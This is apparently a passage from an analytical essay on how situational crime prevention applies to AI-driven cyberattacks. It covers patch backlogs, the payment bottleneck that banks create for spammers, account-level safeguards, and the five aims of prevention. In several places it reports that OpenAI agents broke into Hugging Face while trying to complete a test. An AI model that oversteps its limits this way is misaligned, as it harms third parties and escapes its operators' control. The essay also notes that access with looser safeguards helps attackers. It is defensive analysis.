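In the preceding two months, the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. The ledger probably misses some repairs, since VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. It also seems to leave out software owned by Glasswing's partners, and companies can repair their own code faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

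Open-source software depends more on volunteers. As of May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of such projects, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. From 17 September to 6 October, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript software, stopped handling security reports to give its team a rest. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). No emergency occurred during the break.

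Volunteers also have to sort real flaws from false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Checking reports carefully before sending them spares maintainers some of this work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that narrowed thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

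AI can write repairs too, though it is unclear how well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six complex flaws. Only 26 percent of repairs that involved several parts of a program removed the flaw without materially changing how the program worked. Wheeler's guide for software developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, cites a critical review of that study. The reviewers objected that some prompts specified the wrong fix or barred the models from testing their work. They also found that 86 percent of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the test.

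The two percentages measure different things. A patch can block one attack but leave another route to the same flaw open, and Mierczuk and colleagues found that the models' patches often did this. An attacker blocked by such a patch could change its method and keep the same target.

Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck counted in real attacks. People may have repaired the others in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in. Most of the AI attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses such as published passwords, and a browser with no flaws would not stop an attacker from logging in with a published password.

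### Collecting the proceeds

A thief also has to collect his money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the spam business from email to delivery. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, mapped the websites behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

Most of what the sellers needed was easy to replace. A web address cost less than a dollar in bulk, and there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers to put a site on. Banking services were harder to replace. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the sample. Few banks were willing to accept such business, and opening an account with a new one took days or weeks.

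Levchenko and colleagues measure the damage from losing a resource as the cost of replacing it plus the income lost in the meantime:

$$\text{damage} = R + r \times T$$

where *R* is the replacement cost, *r* the income per day and *T* the number of days without the resource. Suppose a seller earns $5,000 a day. If he loses a web address and replaces it within an hour for a dollar, he loses about $210. If he loses his bank account and needs ten days to open another, he loses $50,000 plus the fees.

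An AI attacker would open an account no faster than a human attacker if the bank took as long to check its application. It could apply to many banks at once to have a new account ready whenever an old one closed. But each application would need a plausible company behind it, and applying more often would not increase the number of banks willing to take the business.

Levchenko and colleagues continued to order goods for four months. Many sellers kept the same bank, and those that changed mostly moved to others already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. This suggests that alternatives were scarce, but nobody had forced the sellers to leave, so it is weaker evidence of what they would have done under pressure. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks that issue credit cards could apply such pressure by refusing certain payments to the listed banks and updating the list faster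 than sellers could open new accounts.

Cryptocurrency has since made this kind of pressure less effective, though probably more so against extortion than against sales to casual buyers. A ransomware victim can send bitcoin straight to the attacker, so no bank has to accept the attacker as a customer. A company that has lost its files will work out how to buy bitcoin, but someone who wants cheap pills may not bother, just as most of one booter's PayPal customers didn't bother.

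Criminals who want ordinary money usually have to exchange their cryptocurrency. Exchanges that check customers' identities can block some of them, though other exchanges check less. An AI attacker that could buy computing power with cryptocurrency would have less need to exchange it.

Banks can still stop fraudulent transfers, whether a person or an AI is behind them. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's model helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million payment after someone broke into a customer's email account.

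None of this restrains an attacker that wants data or damage. A spy needs only a copy of the files, and a saboteur doesn't need to get anything from the victim. OpenAI's agents were trying to complete a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so there were no proceeds to block.

### Computing power and accounts

An AI attacker needs computing power to run. Its operator either pays a company that runs the model or finds machines powerful enough to run it.

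Companies can restrict what an account may do. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for access with fewer safeguards, and tested several levels of access on 50 hacking tasks with its Claude Opus 5.5 model. The Hacker News reports that ordinary accounts could not get past the first prompt in any task. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks at the level for defensive work and none at the level for authorised test attacks. At that second level, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. A stolen account with test-attack access would therefore be very useful to a criminal, at least until Anthropic noticed and closed it.

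Unlike hardening a target, closing an account interrupts the attacks on every target at once, including those nobody has thought to protect. How much this achieves depends on how quickly the operator can move to another supplier. Around 2010, spammers could buy control of 1,000 hijacked computers for about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. Those machines could send spam, but few ordinary computers could run a leading AI model, so an operator working without an account would have to buy, rent or hijack much more expensive ones.

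A shortage of computing power limits the number of attacks but does not necessarily limit displacement. Suppose an attacker has enough computing power for 1,000 attempts a month and succeeds in one in ten attempts on unprotected companies, so it breaks into 100. If half of all companies install a defence that the attacker can recognise at a glance, it makes all 1,000 attempts on the others and still breaks into 100. If it can discover the defence only by making a full attempt, it wastes half its attempts and breaks into 50.

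Halving the attacker's computing power would also reduce the number to 50, no matter how easy the defence was to recognise. When computing power is scarce, defenders therefore have good reason to use protection that is invisible from outside, or decoys that use up the attacker's time.

### Physical work and rivals

Some crimes need things that software can't copy. Murphy and Stone point out that a person can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, but needs access to a laboratory to make a biological weapon and radioactive material to make a radiological one. An AI attacker that could no longer break into companies could not switch to these crimes just because it knew how they worked. It would also need materials that governments can control, or people willing to help.

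Physical work limits an attacker less when strangers do it as ordinary business. The spam sellers that Levchenko and colleagues studied relied on at least 13 suppliers to post their goods. Levchenko and colleagues found no clear bottleneck at this stage and thought suppliers were probably plentiful. An AI attacker with money could probably use suppliers like these too.

Competition among attackers can also reduce displacement. Suppose 100 companies are vulnerable and each attacker can hit ten a year. Three attackers hit 30 companies, and if 20 companies become secure, the attackers still hit 30 of the remaining 80. Ten attackers hit all 100, and securing 20 reduces the total to 80, because rivals are already attacking every company a displaced attacker might turn to. A second attacker could hit the same company again, but may find that the money is gone.

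This limit would be strongest if many operators used similar models, which would tend to find the same weaknesses. The Glasswing ledger hints at such overlap, since the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months. VulnCheck thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. But neither the ledger nor the reports of AI attacks show whether there are enough attackers to interfere with one another.

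### People set the pace, and may run out of time

If attacks get faster, harm arguably won't increase at the same rate, because much of it depends on people and institutions that act slowly. A program might break into 1,000 companies overnight, but a ransomware group earns nothing until managers at those companies decide to pay. A buyer has to want the stolen data, and a money mule has to collect the cash. If these people can handle only ten cases a week, the other break-ins may bring in very little.

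This argument is stronger for extortion and fraud than for sabotage, since software can delete files without waiting for anyone. Companies' defenders are slow too. The agents that Unit 42 described needed only hours to break in, but Anthropic found that serious open-source flaws took two weeks on average to fix, and users then have to install the patch. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline about research by the credit-rating company Moody's.

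AI also leaves users less time to install a patch. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has found signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 can turn Firefox's patches into attacks, as exploit_agent did with other software. The next table uses illustrative numbers to show the share of companies still unpatched when the attack is ready, if that share halves every 90 days or every seven days.

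| Time for the unpatched share to halve | Attack ready after 30 days | Attack ready after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 79% | 99% |
| 7 days | 5% | 91% |

A faster attacker initially makes little difference to companies that repair flaws slowly, because they were mostly exposed anyway. Companies that repair flaws quickly lose most of their advantage, though they still become safe much sooner than the slow ones. An attacker that fails at one company on the first day can therefore choose from nearly all the others. Murphy and Stone similarly argue that companies with weak security will have to repair flaws even faster than today's best defenders do.

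Defenders can shorten their own delays. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September 2026, and Mozilla keeps the details of a repaired flaw private until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks that using AI to find flaws favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). He may be right about browsers, which can update themselves, but he is much less likely to be right about factories that can't restart their computers whenever a patch arrives. Anthropic recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as a second login step and detailed logs.

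### The five aims of prevention

Weisburd's 1997 paper lists 12 techniques of situational crime prevention, starting with target hardening and access control. Cornish and Clarke later expanded the list and grouped the techniques under five aims. The table below gives the human limit that each technique relies on and whether the technique should still discourage an AI attacker from moving to another target. A technique that doesn't discourage such a move can still protect the target that uses it.

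| Aim | Example | Human limit it relies on | Force against an AI attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise effort | Locks, patches, identity checks | Limited effort, familiarity and skill | Much weaker, unless every suitable target has the protection or the next step needs something scarce |
| Raise risk | Patrols, cameras | Fear of punishment | None on the software itself, some on an operator; detection can still end an attack |
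| Reduce rewards | Recovering stolen money, keeping backups | The wish for a worthwhile gain | Mostly kept for crimes that pay, little for spying or sabotage |
| Reduce provocations | Separating rival football fans | Anger and temptation | Little, though a badly designed task may have a similar effect |
| Remove excuses | Clear rules and signs | Conscience | Some on a model trained to follow rules, little on one altered to ignore them |

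These judgements are inferences from evidence on people and a few AI incidents, because no study found so far compares the five aims against AI attackers.

Reducing rewards should hold up best because it doesn't depend on any weakness in the attacker. If a company can restore its files from a backup, it has less reason to pay a ransom, whoever attacked it. But backups have to be widespread, or the attacker can look for a company without them. Many ransomware groups also threaten to publish what they have stolen, and backups don't prevent that.

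The last two aims could matter even for software, if an AI attacks without its operator intending it. OpenAI's agents were persistent, which suggests that a task with no legitimate solution might provoke an attack even without anger. Some of those agents refused to break into Hugging Face, so clearly stating which systems are off limits might stop more of them. Developers can check that a task is solvable and state its limits before they run it, which would cost far less than hardening every company the agents might reach.
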